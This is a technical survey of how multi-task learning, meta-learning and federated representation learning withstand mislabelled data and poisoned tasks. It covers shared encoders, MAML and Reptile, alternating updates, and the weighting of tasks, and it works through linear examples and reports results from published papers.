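# Robustness of multi-task and meta-learning to poisoned tasks and mislabelled data

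## Shared encoders, tasks and the ways training data go wrong

Multi-task learning trains one model on several prediction problems, or tasks, at once. Meta-learning also trains on many tasks, but aims to produce a model that can learn a new task from a few examples. Both save data by sharing most of the model's parameters across tasks. As a result, a task with wrong labels or data chosen by an attacker changes parameters that every other task depends on. Robustness here means maintaining performance on the uncorrupted tasks despite such data.

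### Why tasks are trained together

Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, trained a small neural network to predict steering direction from simulated road images, each a single strip of 32 pixels. The network also predicted eight other things about the road, such as the number of lanes and the position of each edge. All nine outputs shared one hidden layer of 16 units. Its steering error was 15.9% lower than that of the best network trained on steering alone, and 27.7% lower than the average for such networks. All the networks were trained on the same images, so the gain came from the eight extra labels per image.

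A medical example in the same paper shows why extra outputs are useful in practice. Caruana had records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from 78 hospitals and wanted to rank patients by risk before admission. The 35 laboratory results would have helped, but hospitals usually obtain them only after admission, so he could not use them as inputs. He made them additional outputs instead. Error fell at all five risk thresholds he examined, but the difference was statistically significant at only three.

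Caruana also tested whether any extra outputs, even irrelevant ones, would have produced the benefit, and concluded that it came from the information in the extra labels. Because these labels shape the hidden layer, bad ones can make it worse. Tasks are partly protected because their weights on unhelpful hidden units can stay small, but a task cannot recover features that the hidden layer never developed.

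Researchers now call the shared part of such a model the encoder, or shared representation, and the small part specific to each task its head. The model in *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (2025), for example, has one encoder and four heads, for age, gender, income and number of children. This design is called hard parameter sharing. *Multi-Task Learning for Sparsely-Labeled Time Series* (2026) describes it as the most common form of multi-task learning, one that uses less memory but may let tasks interfere with one another more.

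Sharing an encoder can reduce the number of weights to fit. Suppose 200 hospitals each hold 25 labelled cases, with 100 measurements per case. A separate linear model for one hospital has 100 weights to fit from only 25 labels. If the same five combinations of the measurements are enough for every hospital's diagnosis, a shared encoder has 500 weights and the 200 heads have 1,000 in total, all fitted from 5,000 labels. A hospital that joins later has only five weights to fit. This reduction depends on the tasks really having those five combinations in common.

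### The joint objective

Write K for the number of tasks, n for the number of labelled examples in each, B for the shared encoder and w_k for the head of task k. Joint training minimises a weighted sum of the task losses:

$$\min_{B,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\,L_k(B,w_k),\qquad L_k(B,w_k)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(w_k^\top B(x_{ki}),\,y_{ki}\big)$$

Here x_ki is the i-th input of task k, y_ki is its recorded label, and ℓ measures how far the prediction is from that label. The encoder turns the input into features B(x), and the head combines them into a prediction. In a linear model, B is a matrix with one column per feature, and B(x) is Bᵀx. The task weights λ_k are non-negative and sum to one. *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses an objective of this form, with weights that may stay fixed or change during training.

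In the formula, the labels of task 3 appear only in L_3, so they have no direct effect on w_7, the head of task 7. But the gradient with respect to B is the weighted sum of the gradients from all K tasks, so an error in task 3 affects task 7 through the shared features.

### Learning to learn a task from 25 images

Joint training deals with a fixed list of known tasks, while meta-learning aims at future tasks. *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes joint training as having a single level of optimisation, to which meta-learning adds a higher level, the meta-objective. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) write that the method "treats entire tasks as training examples".

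The usual test problem is the 5-way 5-shot task, which has five classes and five labelled examples of each. Such tasks are often built from miniImageNet, a standard collection of 100 image classes with 600 images each, of which 64 classes are used for training. Each training task uses five of those 64 classes. The model adapts on a support set of 25 labelled images, five from each class, and is then scored on a query set of other images from the same classes, say 15 of each, or 75 in total. Training over many such tasks is called meta-training. Afterwards, the model learns from the support set of a task whose classes were not used in meta-training, and this step is called adaptation.

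Sixty-four classes yield about 7.6 million different sets of five, so the tasks overlap heavily. One mislabelled photograph can appear in many of them, sometimes in the support set and sometimes in the query set. When each task comes from a separate hospital, a wrong diagnosis appears only in the task of the hospital that recorded it.

Finn and colleagues' algorithm, known as MAML, looks for starting parameters θ from which a few gradient steps are enough. Here θ holds the encoder together with a starting head. Write L_k^S for the loss on the support set of task k and L_k^Q for the loss on its query set. The inner update adapts the model to one task:

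$$\theta_k'=\theta-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_k^{S}(\theta)$$

The outer update then changes the starting point, according to how well the adapted models do on their query sets:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_{k}L_k^{Q}(\theta_k')$$

The sum runs over the tasks in the current batch, and α and β are step sizes. Because θ_k' depends on θ, computing the outer gradient requires differentiating through the inner step, which introduces second derivatives. First-order MAML ignores them to reduce computation.

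Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, proposed an algorithm called Reptile that does without the division into support and query sets. It takes several ordinary gradient steps on one task, arrives at parameters θ̃_k, and moves the starting point part of the way there. With a batch of m tasks the update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\beta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big(\tilde\theta_k-\theta\big)$$

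With a single inner step, Reptile is stochastic gradient descent on the average task loss. Nichol and colleagues show that with more steps, the update also moves the parameters towards values where gradients from different batches of the same task point the same way, so that learning from one batch helps on another. This is useful when labels are correct, but it offers no obvious protection against a task whose labels are consistently wrong, because the gradients from its batches may also agree.

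Metric-based learners adapt to a new task without taking gradient steps. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) introduced a method in which an encoder turns the support images into feature vectors, the average vector for each class becomes its prototype, and each query image is assigned to the class with the nearest prototype. These methods still depend on a shared encoder, and in effect so does MAML. *Bridging Multi-Task Learning and Meta-Learning* (2021) points to evidence that MAML implicitly learns a representation and that this is the key to its success.

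A one-parameter toy version of MAML suggests that it matters which of the two sets holds the wrong labels. The loss is ½(θ − c)², where the target c is 1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. θ starts at 0, and α is 0.5.

- With both sets correct, the inner step goes to 0.5 and the outer update moves θ by +0.25β.
- With only the query set wrong, the outer update moves θ by −0.75β, which is the wrong direction and three times as far.
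- With only the support set wrong, the inner step goes to −0.5. The correct query set then registers a large error, and the outer update moves θ by +0.75β, the right direction but too far.

The asymmetry follows from the formulas, although a deep network will not behave this neatly. Query labels define success, while support labels decide only where the adapted model ends up before scoring. *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (2025) uses this asymmetry by adding artificial errors to the support labels during training and keeping the query labels clean, so that the model learns to adapt from unreliable annotators. Reptile has no separate query set to act as a check. In the same toy problem, one inner step on wrong labels moves its starting point by −0.5β.

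### Who corrupts what

ε denotes the contamination fraction, the share of tasks whose data may be arbitrary. Few-shot papers often use K for the number of shots, and Nichol and colleagues use ε for the outer step size, which is β above. For each of five kinds of corruption, the table gives the cause, what changes, and what a defender can safely assume.

| Kind | Who or what causes it | What it alters | What a defender can assume |
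|---|---|---|---|
| Random label errors | Hurried annotators, ambiguous cases, automatic labelling | Scattered labels in support sets, query sets or both | Errors follow no pattern beyond a rate, which may differ by task; correct labels usually outnumber wrong ones |
| Systematic label errors | A biased annotator, a local coding rule, a faulty instrument | Labels of certain classes or inputs, often in support and query sets alike | The same mistake recurs; more data from the same source repeat it |
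| Outlier tasks | Often nobody: a different population, or a dataset that does not belong | The whole task | Only that such tasks make up at most a share ε |
| Poisoned tasks | An attacker who supplies or edits a task's data | Support set, query set or the whole task | A limit on the attacker's share of the tasks or examples, but none on the cunning of the choice |
| Byzantine updates | A hostile, hijacked or broken participant in distributed training | The update that the participant sends, whatever its data | Only a limit on how many participants misbehave; their updates may be arbitrary |

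Data can be mislabelled without an attacker. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, trace label errors to ambiguity, bias and systematic mistakes, and warn that large networks can memorise whatever labels they receive. In multi-task learning the error rate tends to vary from task to task because, as He and colleagues explain, the tasks come from diverse sources that collected their data in different ways. If one hospital's yes-or-no labels are wrong at random 20% of the time, even a perfect model will disagree with 20% of them, and training cannot remove the resulting loss. Excess risk excludes this loss by subtracting the lowest expected loss attainable on the task from the model's expected loss, so it measures only what training could still improve.

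Systematic errors are harder to classify as harmful or harmless. If an annotator swaps the names of two dog breeds in both the support and query sets of a few-shot task, a prototype-based learner is unaffected, because it only has to keep the classes apart. If the annotator swaps the names only in the support set, every query image of those breeds is scored as wrong for a model that separated them correctly. If a hospital records all mild cases as healthy, training on its labels encourages the encoder to discard the distinction between mild and healthy cases, which other hospitals need.

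A few-shot task can contain unsuitable images as well as wrong labels. *Reliable Few-shot Learning under Dual Noises* (2025) considers support and query images with cluttered backgrounds, and images from outside the task's classes. Accuracy after adaptation falls sharply as the share of such images in the support set rises.

Statistical theory mostly treats outlier tasks and poisoned tasks the same way, assuming that their data may be anything. This assumption is pessimistic when the cause is a misfiled dataset, but a guarantee proved under it also holds against an attacker. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026) credits Qiao and Valiant's 2018 work with results on what a learner can and cannot achieve when an adversary corrupts datasets.

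Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies*, distinguish three powers an attacker can have during training: adding new examples, modifying existing ones, and interfering with the learning algorithm. Someone who poisons a task has the first two. The attacker may aim to cause general damage or to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern. In Rezaei and Liu's example, the attacker adds training photographs of John in a special hat, and the trained system then identifies anyone in that hat as John.

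A Byzantine participant in federated learning can also interfere with the algorithm, at least on its own machine. Participants train on private data and send only their updates to a central server. Rezaei and Liu point out that the server cannot inspect the data and that an attacker can join by impersonating a participant. The attacker can even send an update that no dataset could produce. If 99 participants send the value 1 and one sends −1,000, the average is −9.01. To prevent this, robust aggregators combine updates by rules that keep the result near the honest participants' average.

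This section does not cover evasion attacks, in which someone alters the input to a trained model at test time, for example by adding an imperceptible perturbation to a stop sign. It also does not cover meta-learning used to clean labels within a single task, where a small trusted set guides the reweighting or correction of the other examples, as in the methods that Zhang and colleagues analyse and in *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026).

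### Five per cent of the labels or five per cent of the tasks

A dataset of 100 tasks with 100 labels each might contain 500 wrong labels. The errors may be scattered, five to a task, or they may fill five tasks completely and leave 95 clean. The overall error rate is 5% either way, but the two problems call for different remedies.

When the errors are scattered at random, the labels in every task are still mostly correct. With labels of +1 and −1, the average label for a given input shrinks to 90% of its original value (95% correct minus 5% wrong), and collecting more examples per task makes that average easier to estimate. More examples don't help when all of a task's labels are wrong. If each of the 100 tasks doubles in size, the five bad ones contain 200 wrong labels instead of 100.

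A filter suited to scattered errors fails when the errors fill whole tasks, and vice versa, even if it identifies the worst labels or tasks perfectly. With 100 tasks of 100 labels each and 500 wrong labels in total, a filter that removes the five worst labels from every task discards all 500 errors if they are spread evenly. If they fill five tasks, it discards only 25 of them, along with 475 correct labels. A filter that removes the five worst tasks discards all 500 errors if they fill those tasks, but only 25, along with 475 correct labels, if they are spread evenly.

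The contamination fraction, ε, also differs sharply between the cases. If five tasks in a hundred are wholly wrong, ε = 0.05. If errors are scattered across every task, no task is entirely clean, so a strict count gives ε = 1. A guarantee that assumes a clean majority of tasks then no longer applies, even though the data are in fairly good condition. In few-shot learning, if each label has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 72% of 25-image support sets contain at least one error. If 5% of tasks are wholly wrong instead, the other 95% have no errors.

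## How wrong labels change a shared encoder through alternating updates

Scattered label errors and wholly bad tasks both affect the shared encoder through the gradient that each task contributes. The damage depends partly on the order in which training updates the heads and the encoder. Papers on multi-task learning use "alternating" to mean either switching between tasks from batch to batch or switching between updates to the heads and updates to the encoder.

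### Switching between tasks

Luong, Le and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-Task Sequence to Sequence Learning*, used the first kind to train translation models alongside other tasks. Each task has a mixing ratio ρ_k, and training repeats three steps:

1. Pick a task k at random, with probability ρ_k divided by the sum of all the ratios.
2. Draw a batch of examples from task k only.
3. Take one gradient step on that batch, changing the shared parameters and the task's own parameters together.

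Averaged over the random choice of task, these steps follow the gradient of the joint objective, with task weights λ_k = ρ_k / Σ_j ρ_j. The ratios therefore determine how often a task with wrong labels changes the encoder.

The ratio of updates between tasks matters even when the labels are good. In one experiment, English-to-German translation shared its encoder with a parser, which works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The parser had 40,000 training examples and the translator had 4.5 million. Training on one parsing batch for every 100 translation batches raised the translator's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 14.3 to 15.8. One for every 10 gave 15.1, and equal numbers gave 14.7. Luong and colleagues attributed the smaller gains to overfitting on the small parsing corpus. In a second experiment, German-to-English translation shared its decoder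 with an image captioner, and training on equal numbers of batches lowered the score from 17.8 for translation alone to 16.7.

This scheme also makes heads lag behind the encoder. A task with a ratio of 0.01 updates its head about once per hundred encoder updates, so its next gradient comes from a head fitted to older features.

### Switching between heads and encoder

The second kind of alternation keeps the heads up to date. Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, proposed an algorithm called FedRep for federated learning. Each participant, or client, is a task. One round has four steps:

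1. The server sends the current encoder B to a random selection of clients.
2. Each selected client holds B fixed and takes many gradient steps on its own head w_k.
3. The client then holds w_k fixed and takes one or a few gradient steps on its copy of B.
4. The client returns its copy of B, but not its head, and the server averages the copies.

In the linear version that Collins and colleagues analyse, step 2 finds the best head exactly and step 3 is a single gradient step. After averaging, the server makes the columns of B perpendicular and gives them unit length. Their theorem assumes that every label is exactly right and that the inputs are isotropic, meaning the measurements are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Under these assumptions, given enough examples and a starting encoder that is not too far off, the distance to the correct encoder shrinks by a constant factor each round.

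From here on, "alternating updates" means this second scheme. It refits each task's head to the task's labels, right or wrong, just before the task changes the encoder.

### The encoder gradient is a residual times a head

Take a linear encoder and squared loss, with a factor of ½ for convenience:

$$L_k(B,w_k)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_{ki}^2,\qquad r_{ki}=w_k^\top B^\top x_{ki}-y_{ki}$$

The residual r_ki is the prediction minus the recorded label. Differentiating with respect to B gives

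$$\nabla_B L_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_{ki}\,x_{ki}\,w_k^\top$$

Each example contributes the product of its residual, its input and the task's head to the encoder update. A wrong label affects this product twice, by distorting the head in step 2 and by changing the residual in step 3. Since the fitted head and the residual are both linear in the labels, the encoder update is quadratic in them.

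A task with four examples shows the two entries. The inputs are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the correct label is the first measurement in each input, so the labels are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The encoder has a single feature with the correct weights, b = (1, 0). With correct labels, the head is 1 and every residual is zero, so the encoder does not change. Now suppose someone records the first label as −1.

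- The refitted head falls from 1 to 0.5.
- The residual on the mislabelled example is 1.5. The residuals on the three correct examples, which were zero, are now 0.5 in size, because the head no longer fits them.
- The encoder gradient is (0, 0.25), so the next step gives b some weight on the second measurement, which has nothing to do with the correct labels.

If the head had stayed at 1, the gradient would have been (0.5, 0.5). Refitting the head halved the sideways part and removed the part along b. The head therefore absorbs some of the error, and the rest reaches the encoder. A quarter of the remaining sideways part comes from the three correctly labelled examples.

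The direction of the gradient depends on which label is wrong. An error on (1, 1) or (−1, −1) gives a gradient of (0, 0.25), and an error on either of the other two points gives (0, −0.25). When the server averages these gradients across many tasks, they tend to cancel if each task has one error in a random place, but they add up if every task mislabels (1, 1).

### One batch for both steps, or two

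The proof by Collins and colleagues uses the same batch to fit the head and to compute the encoder gradient. This is harmless when the labels are exact. When they contain errors, the same label errors affect both the head and the residuals, so the errors in the two are correlated.

Write e_i for the error in label i, with mean zero and variance σ², and z_i = b·x_i for the single feature. The errors shift the fitted head by

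$$\delta=\frac{\sum_i z_i e_i}{\sum_i z_i^2}$$

The encoder gradient then contains the product of δ and the average of e_i x_i. If the head comes from one batch and the gradient from another, the two factors are independent and their product averages to zero over many tasks. If both come from the same batch, the product has a mean of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\sum_i z_i x_i}{\sum_i z_i^2}$$

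With σ² = 1, n = 25 and isotropic inputs, this is a vector of length about 0.04. The mean does not depend on the number of tasks K. *Sample-Efficient Linear Representation Learning from Non-IID Non-Isotropic Data* (Zhang, Toso and colleagues, 2023) identified this bias and argued that it removes the main benefit of having many tasks.

Their remedy splits each task's data. One part fits the head and the other gives the encoder gradient, which the method also multiplies by the inverse covariance of the inputs, to correct for measurements that are correlated or unequal in scale. Write dist for the distance between the learned encoder's features and the correct ones, where 0 is a perfect match. Each round then satisfies, with high probability,

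$$\text{dist}_{\text{new}}\ \le\ \rho\cdot\text{dist}_{\text{old}}+\frac{C}{\sqrt{K\,n}},\qquad \rho<1$$

The remaining error now falls as the total number of examples across all tasks grows. The data used to fit the heads doesn't need to grow past a certain threshold, because a roughly correct head is good enough. The guarantee holds only if the encoder starts close to the right answer and the part of each task's data used for the gradient has at least as many examples as there are measurements. The hospitals in the earlier example, with 25 cases and 100 measurements each, would not meet the second condition.

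In a simulation with 50 measurements, seven shared features and 100 new examples per task in each round, the ordinary same-batch method stalled far from the correct encoder, while the modified method came close to it. The comparison doesn't show how much of the failure came from reusing noisy labels, because the inputs were also mildly non-isotropic and the modified method corrects for that too.

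The algebra suggests that reuse is sometimes harmless. The head error δ also changes the predictions, which adds a second term to the gradient. If the head is the exact least-squares fit and the label errors are independent with equal variance, the mean of this term cancels the bias exactly. The cancellation fails when some kinds of input have noisier labels than others, when errors are correlated across examples, or when the head has taken only a few gradient steps. Ambiguous cases usually have noisier labels, so a real dataset will rarely meet all the conditions.

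Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, also assume two independent batches per round. They call this an artifact that separates the error in fitting the head from the noise in the encoder update, and write that in practice a client can partition or resample one local dataset. Splitting leaves little data for each step when labels are scarce, since a hospital with 25 labels would have about a dozen per step. It also helps only with errors that are independent between the two parts, which excludes errors from a coding rule that mislabels mild cases in both.

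### Two clean tasks and a bad one

Systematic errors remain when every task has unlimited data, so the clearest way to see their effect is to leave sampling noise out. Suppose that inputs are isotropic and have two measurements, and that the encoder is again a single unit vector b. The labels of task k are a linear function of the inputs with coefficients a_k. In this setting, as Collins and colleagues note, the expected loss of task k is

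$$\tfrac12\,\lVert w_k b-a_k\rVert^2$$

For a fixed b, the best head is w_k = b·a_k. Substituting it back leaves a loss of ½(‖a_k‖² − (b·a_k)²). Minimising the total over all tasks is therefore the same as maximising

$$\sum_k (b\cdot a_k)^2=b^\top M b,\qquad M=\sum_k a_k a_k^\top$$

The matrix a_k a_kᵀ is the outer product of the coefficient vector a_k with itself, and the best b is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, proved a more general version for tasks that have the same inputs. In their result, an encoder with s features ends up spanning the top s directions of the weighted sum of the tasks' label outer products, after adjusting for the input covariance.

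Let two clean tasks have coefficients (1, 0), so that their labels equal the first measurement. The third task should be the same, but whoever recorded its labels added the second measurement, which gives it coefficients (1, 1). Then

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix's largest eigenvalue is 2 + √2, with eigenvector b = (0.924, 0.383), which lies 22.5 degrees from the correct direction. A clean task can now recover only the part of its signal along b, so it loses sin²(22.5°), or about 14.6%, of the variance in its labels.

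The next table follows alternating updates from a perfect start, with a step size of 1 and the gradient averaged over the three tasks.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder b | (1, 0) | (0.949, 0.316) | (0.926, 0.379) | (0.924, 0.383) |
| Angle from the correct direction | 0° | 18.4° | 22.2° | 22.5° |
| Best head of each clean task | 1 | 0.949 | 0.926 | 0.924 |
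| Best head of the bad task | 1 | 1.265 | 1.304 | 1.307 |
| Signal lost by each clean task | 0% | 10.0% | 14.3% | 14.6% |

In round 1, all three heads equal 1. The clean tasks have no residual, so their gradients are zero. The bad task's gradient is (0, −1), so the average over the three tasks is (0, −⅓), and the encoder b moves to (1, ⅓) before being rescaled to unit length. Most of the damage happens in this step, because the clean tasks produce no opposing gradient until the encoder has moved.

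In round 2, the clean tasks offset most of the bad task's effect on the second component of b, together contributing −0.569 against its +0.759. The net change after averaging is only 0.063. The bad task's head has grown from 1 to 1.265 because the encoder now fits that task better, and this larger head multiplies the task's residuals. The clean heads have shrunk. The contributions balance at 22.5 degrees, halfway between the clean direction and the bad one. The balance point is halfway because the bad task's vector, (1, 1), has squared length 2, which equals the combined squared length of the two clean tasks' vectors.

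This calculation doesn't depend on the number of examples, so collecting more data for any of the three tasks would not move b back. A new clean task added later, with only its head trained, would lose the same 14.6%.

### What the bad task's labels decide

Changing the third task's labels, while leaving the two clean tasks alone, gives very different results.

| Labels of the third task | Its coefficients | Angle of b | Signal lost by each clean task |
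|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (1, 0) | 0° | 0% |
| Second measurement added | (1, 1) | 22.5° | 14.6% |
| All inverted | (−1, 0) | 0° | 0% |
| 20% flipped at random | (0.6, 0) | 0° | 0% |
| Only the second measurement, times 1.4 | (0, 1.4) | 0° | 0% |
| Only the second measurement, times 1.5 | (0, 1.5) | 90° | 100% |

Inverting every label in a task does not harm the encoder, because the head becomes −1 and absorbs the whole error. The outer product of (−1, 0) with itself is the same as that of (1, 0), so the inverted task supports the correct direction as strongly as a clean one. In a task with many classes, the head can likewise absorb any consistent renaming of the classes by reordering its outputs.

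Randomly flipping ±1 labels at rate p multiplies both the task's average labels and its coefficients by 1 − 2p. The task's pull on b is quadratic in the labels, so it is multiplied by (1 − 2p)². At a flip rate of 20%, the pull is 36% of its original strength, and at 50% it is zero. At 100%, every label is inverted and the pull is back to full strength.

A mislabelled task of this kind contributes less information about the direction of b but does not bias it. With 20% of its labels flipped, a task needs roughly 2.8 times as many examples (1/0.36) to estimate the direction of its coefficients as precisely as it would with correct labels.

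The last two rows involve a task that uses only the second measurement, with coefficients (0, c). Here M is diagonal, with entries 2 and c², and b aligns with the measurement whose entry is larger. The encoder is therefore useful only to the clean tasks while c² is below 2, and only to the third task once c² exceeds 2. The scale of the labels matters as much as their direction, and a mistake in units could be enough to push c² past 2. Rescaling every task's labels to unit variance guards against this. It would also reduce the (1, 1) task's effect on b from 22.5 to 13.3 degrees, and the resulting loss from 14.6% to 5.3%.

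One bad task in three is a high proportion. If a share ε of many tasks has coefficients (1, 1) and the rest have (1, 0), the angle θ satisfies tan 2θ = 2ε/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.05, θ is three degrees and each clean task loses about 0.3% of its signal. The loss is this small only because the bad labels have an ordinary scale. If the same 5% of tasks have coefficients (1, 10), b ends up 83 degrees away and the clean tasks lose more than 98% of their signal. A low share of bad tasks therefore offers little protection if their data can be arbitrary.

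The same error rate can leave the encoder intact or badly distort it, depending on which labels are wrong. Suppose that every task contains the four inputs used earlier, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), in equal numbers, and that a quarter of all labels are wrong. If the errors fall at random, the coefficients shrink to (0.5, 0) and b stays correct. If all the errors fall on the (1, 1) inputs, the coefficients become (0.5, −0.5), which turns the encoder by 45 degrees and loses half the signal.

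Random errors mainly reduce precision, while systematic errors cause bias. But random errors in clean tasks can also make a biased task more harmful. In the original example, flipping 20% of the labels in the two clean tasks cuts their pull to 36% of its original strength. The (1, 1) task then pulls b to 35.1 degrees instead of 22.5, and each clean task loses 33% of its signal instead of 14.6%. Flips count as random here only if their rate is the same for every input. If hurried annotators make more mistakes on unusual cases, part of the error is systematic.

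All of these losses arise because three tasks must share a single feature. Wu and colleagues proved that if the encoder has at least as many features as there are tasks, some optimal solution fits every task as well as separate training would. In the example, a second feature would let the encoder represent both measurements, and the bad task would do no harm. But the clean tasks would then gain nothing from each other, because the limit on the encoder's size is also what makes sharing useful, and each new task would have two weights to learn instead of one.

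Even correct labels can make the shared encoder worse for another task if the two tasks' inputs differ enough. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, two tasks had nearly the same coefficients (cosine similarity 0.96), but their inputs varied mostly in different directions. Training them together reduced performance on the target task until the other task had many examples, after which it helped. A drop in performance on one task therefore doesn't prove that another task's labels are wrong.

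### Why a shared initial head gives less protection

An inverted task is harmless in the example because its head can reach −1. In MAML, the head starts from a shared value and takes only a few adaptation steps on each task, so it may stop well short of the best value for that task.

With b fixed at (1, 0), suppose the two clean tasks need a head of 1 and the inverted task needs a head of −1. Each task starts from a shared value w₀ and takes one gradient step of size 0.5, which closes half of the gap to its target. The w₀ that minimises the total loss after adaptation is ⅓, the average of the three targets. A clean task then adapts from ⅓ to ⅔ and loses 11% of its signal to the remaining error. It would lose nothing if each task had a separate, fully refitted head.

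The encoder keeps its direction here, but every future task starts from a worse point. More adaptation steps would reduce the loss, and a step size of 1 would remove it in this simple case.

Switching between tasks batch by batch has a milder version of the same weakness. Each task has its own head, but that head changes only on the task's own batches. If the inverted task's head is still at +0.5 when its next batch arrives, the gradient from that batch pushes b away from the correct direction, towards (−1, 0). The task's later batches keep pushing b that way until the head changes sign.

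### How far the linear account carries over to deep networks

In deep networks, the gradient still contains the product of residual and head. Toso and colleagues write the gradient for a nonlinear encoder as this product passed back through the encoder's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its features with respect to its parameters. But the rule about where training ends up does not carry over in general. Wu and colleagues state that their result for linear encoders does not extend to ReLU networks, a common type of nonlinear network.

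If the linear account is right, a separate head should absorb much of a systematic labelling error. Gaddy, Kouzemtchenko and colleagues (2020) tested something very close to this in *Overcoming Conflicting Data when Updating a Neural Semantic Parser*. Their model turns spoken-style requests about navigation and events into structured commands. They simulated five changes to the command format, each of which left hundreds or thousands of training labels out of date. For each change they had only 100 newly labelled requests, half of them affected by the change.

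Training one model on the old and new data mixed together gave 49.9% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 69.7% when the old and new labels had separate output layers but shared the encoder and the rest of the decoder, and to 74.7% when every outdated label was corrected. On the requests that the change affected, the figures were 3.1%, 65.5% and 78.4%. The extra output layer therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost to the outdated labels. However, accuracy on similar requests that the change did not affect fell from 71.2% with mixed data to 65.5%, because the old labels for such requests, though still correct, no longer trained the new output layer.

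The protection from a separate output layer varied with the type of error. In one of the five changes, the old labels used the name of a related command but kept all the details. A separate output layer reached 85.6% on the affected requests, close to the 86.8% from correcting every label. In another change, the old labels left out a detail, and a separate output layer reached only 39.0%, compared with 73.4% from correcting every label. This fits the idea that a separate output layer can account for a different name but cannot supply information that the labels never contained. There were only one or two changes of each type, so the pattern is no more than suggestive. Correcting every label also gives the new output layer many more examples to learn from, so the remaining gap does not directly measure damage to the encoder.

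In a smaller experiment, Gaddy and colleagues trained one head on both outdated and correct labels. With 50 of each for the affected requests, accuracy on those requests was 35.6%, against 57.6% without the outdated labels. With 200 correct labels and 50 outdated ones, it was 58.6% against 69.8%. The outdated labels still lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points when correct labels outnumbered them four to one, as one would expect from systematic errors.

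The evidence on fitting heads more thoroughly comes from clean or nearly clean labels, so it doesn't show what happens when labels are wrong. In simulations with very little label noise, Collins and colleagues compared one head step per round, ten steps and an exact fit. The exact fit converged fastest, and its advantage grew with the number of clients. On real image and text data, FedRep was more accurate than FedPer, an earlier method that updates heads and encoder simultaneously, in all seven settings, by 0.3 to 3.2 percentage points. With wrong labels, more head steps would help a head absorb a consistent error, but they would also fit it more closely to random errors in a small batch.

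Encoder size also matters in deep networks. Wu and colleagues trained a recurrent network on six text classification tasks and varied the width of the shared layer. Accuracy peaked at a width of 100, while the best separate models had a combined width of 1,205. Average accuracy was 85.1% with sharing and 82.6% without. Two of the six tasks did worse with sharing, one by seven points, so tasks competed for features even without added label noise.

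The same paper tests random errors once, on pairs of diagnoses from a large collection of chest X-rays. It replaced 20% of one task's labels with random ones and left the other task's labels alone. Weighting the tasks with a method that looks for directions they have in common improved the average score by 1.0 point over equal weights. The score is the area under the curve, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. If the random labels were yes or no with equal chance, the noisy task's pull would be 64% of its normal strength under the linear account. A small gain from reweighting is compatible with that, but the test did not separate damage to the encoder from damage to the noisy task's own head.

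Freezing the encoder removes step 3, so wrong labels can affect only the head of their own task, but the features can't improve. Stopping early is less reliable. In the three-task example, an encoder that starts at (1, 0) is only 1.9 degrees off after one round with a step size of 0.1. But one that starts at (0, 1) is still 71.6 degrees off after a round with a step size of 1, and each clean task would lose 90% of its signal if training stopped there. Early stopping protects an encoder that was already good, such as one pretrained on other data. These are predictions from the linear model. The experiments above measure the accuracy of whole models, and do not compare the encoder layer by layer or test freezing and early stopping against wrong labels.

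In some systems the encoder produces the labels, a case the linear account does not cover. Troisemaine, Flocon-Cholet and colleagues (2022), in *A Method for Discovering Novel Classes in Tabular Data*, trained one head on known classes and another to group unlabelled examples into new classes. For each batch, they updated the encoder twice, first together with the first head and then with the second. The second head has no human labels, so it learns from pseudo-labels, which mark two examples as the same class if the encoder gives them similar features.

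These labels change when the encoder changes, a problem that Troisemaine and colleagues call a moving target. A distortion in the encoder can therefore create wrong labels that reinforce the distortion. To limit this, Troisemaine and colleagues penalise the model for predicting different classes for an example and a slightly altered copy. Without the penalty, accuracy on a satellite-image dataset fell from 91.4% to 63.9%. The penalty also discourages overfitting in general, so the changing labels probably account for only part of the drop.

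## Weighting tasks when some of them are mislabelled

A task's effect on the shared encoder is its gradient multiplied by its weight λ_k, so a lower weight on a mislabelled task limits the damage. Many methods adjust the weights during training, but most try to stop easy tasks from crowding out hard ones by giving more weight to tasks on which the model does badly. He and colleagues point out that a model also does badly on a task with noisy labels, however long it trains.

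### A high loss with little left to learn

Suppose task 1 has noisy labels, so training cannot reduce its loss below 0.5, and its current loss is 0.6. Task 2 has clean labels and a current loss of 0.3, which could fall to 0. Training can still reduce the loss by 0.3 on task 2 but by only 0.1 on task 1.

A common update rule starts with equal weights, multiplies each weight by the exponential of its task's score, and rescales the weights to sum to one. The table shows the weights after ten updates with a step size of 1 and the losses held fixed.

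| Score | Growth factor of task 1 | Growth factor of task 2 | Final weight of task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | e⁶ | e³ | 0.95 |
| Excess risk (loss minus floor) | e¹ | e³ | 0.12 |

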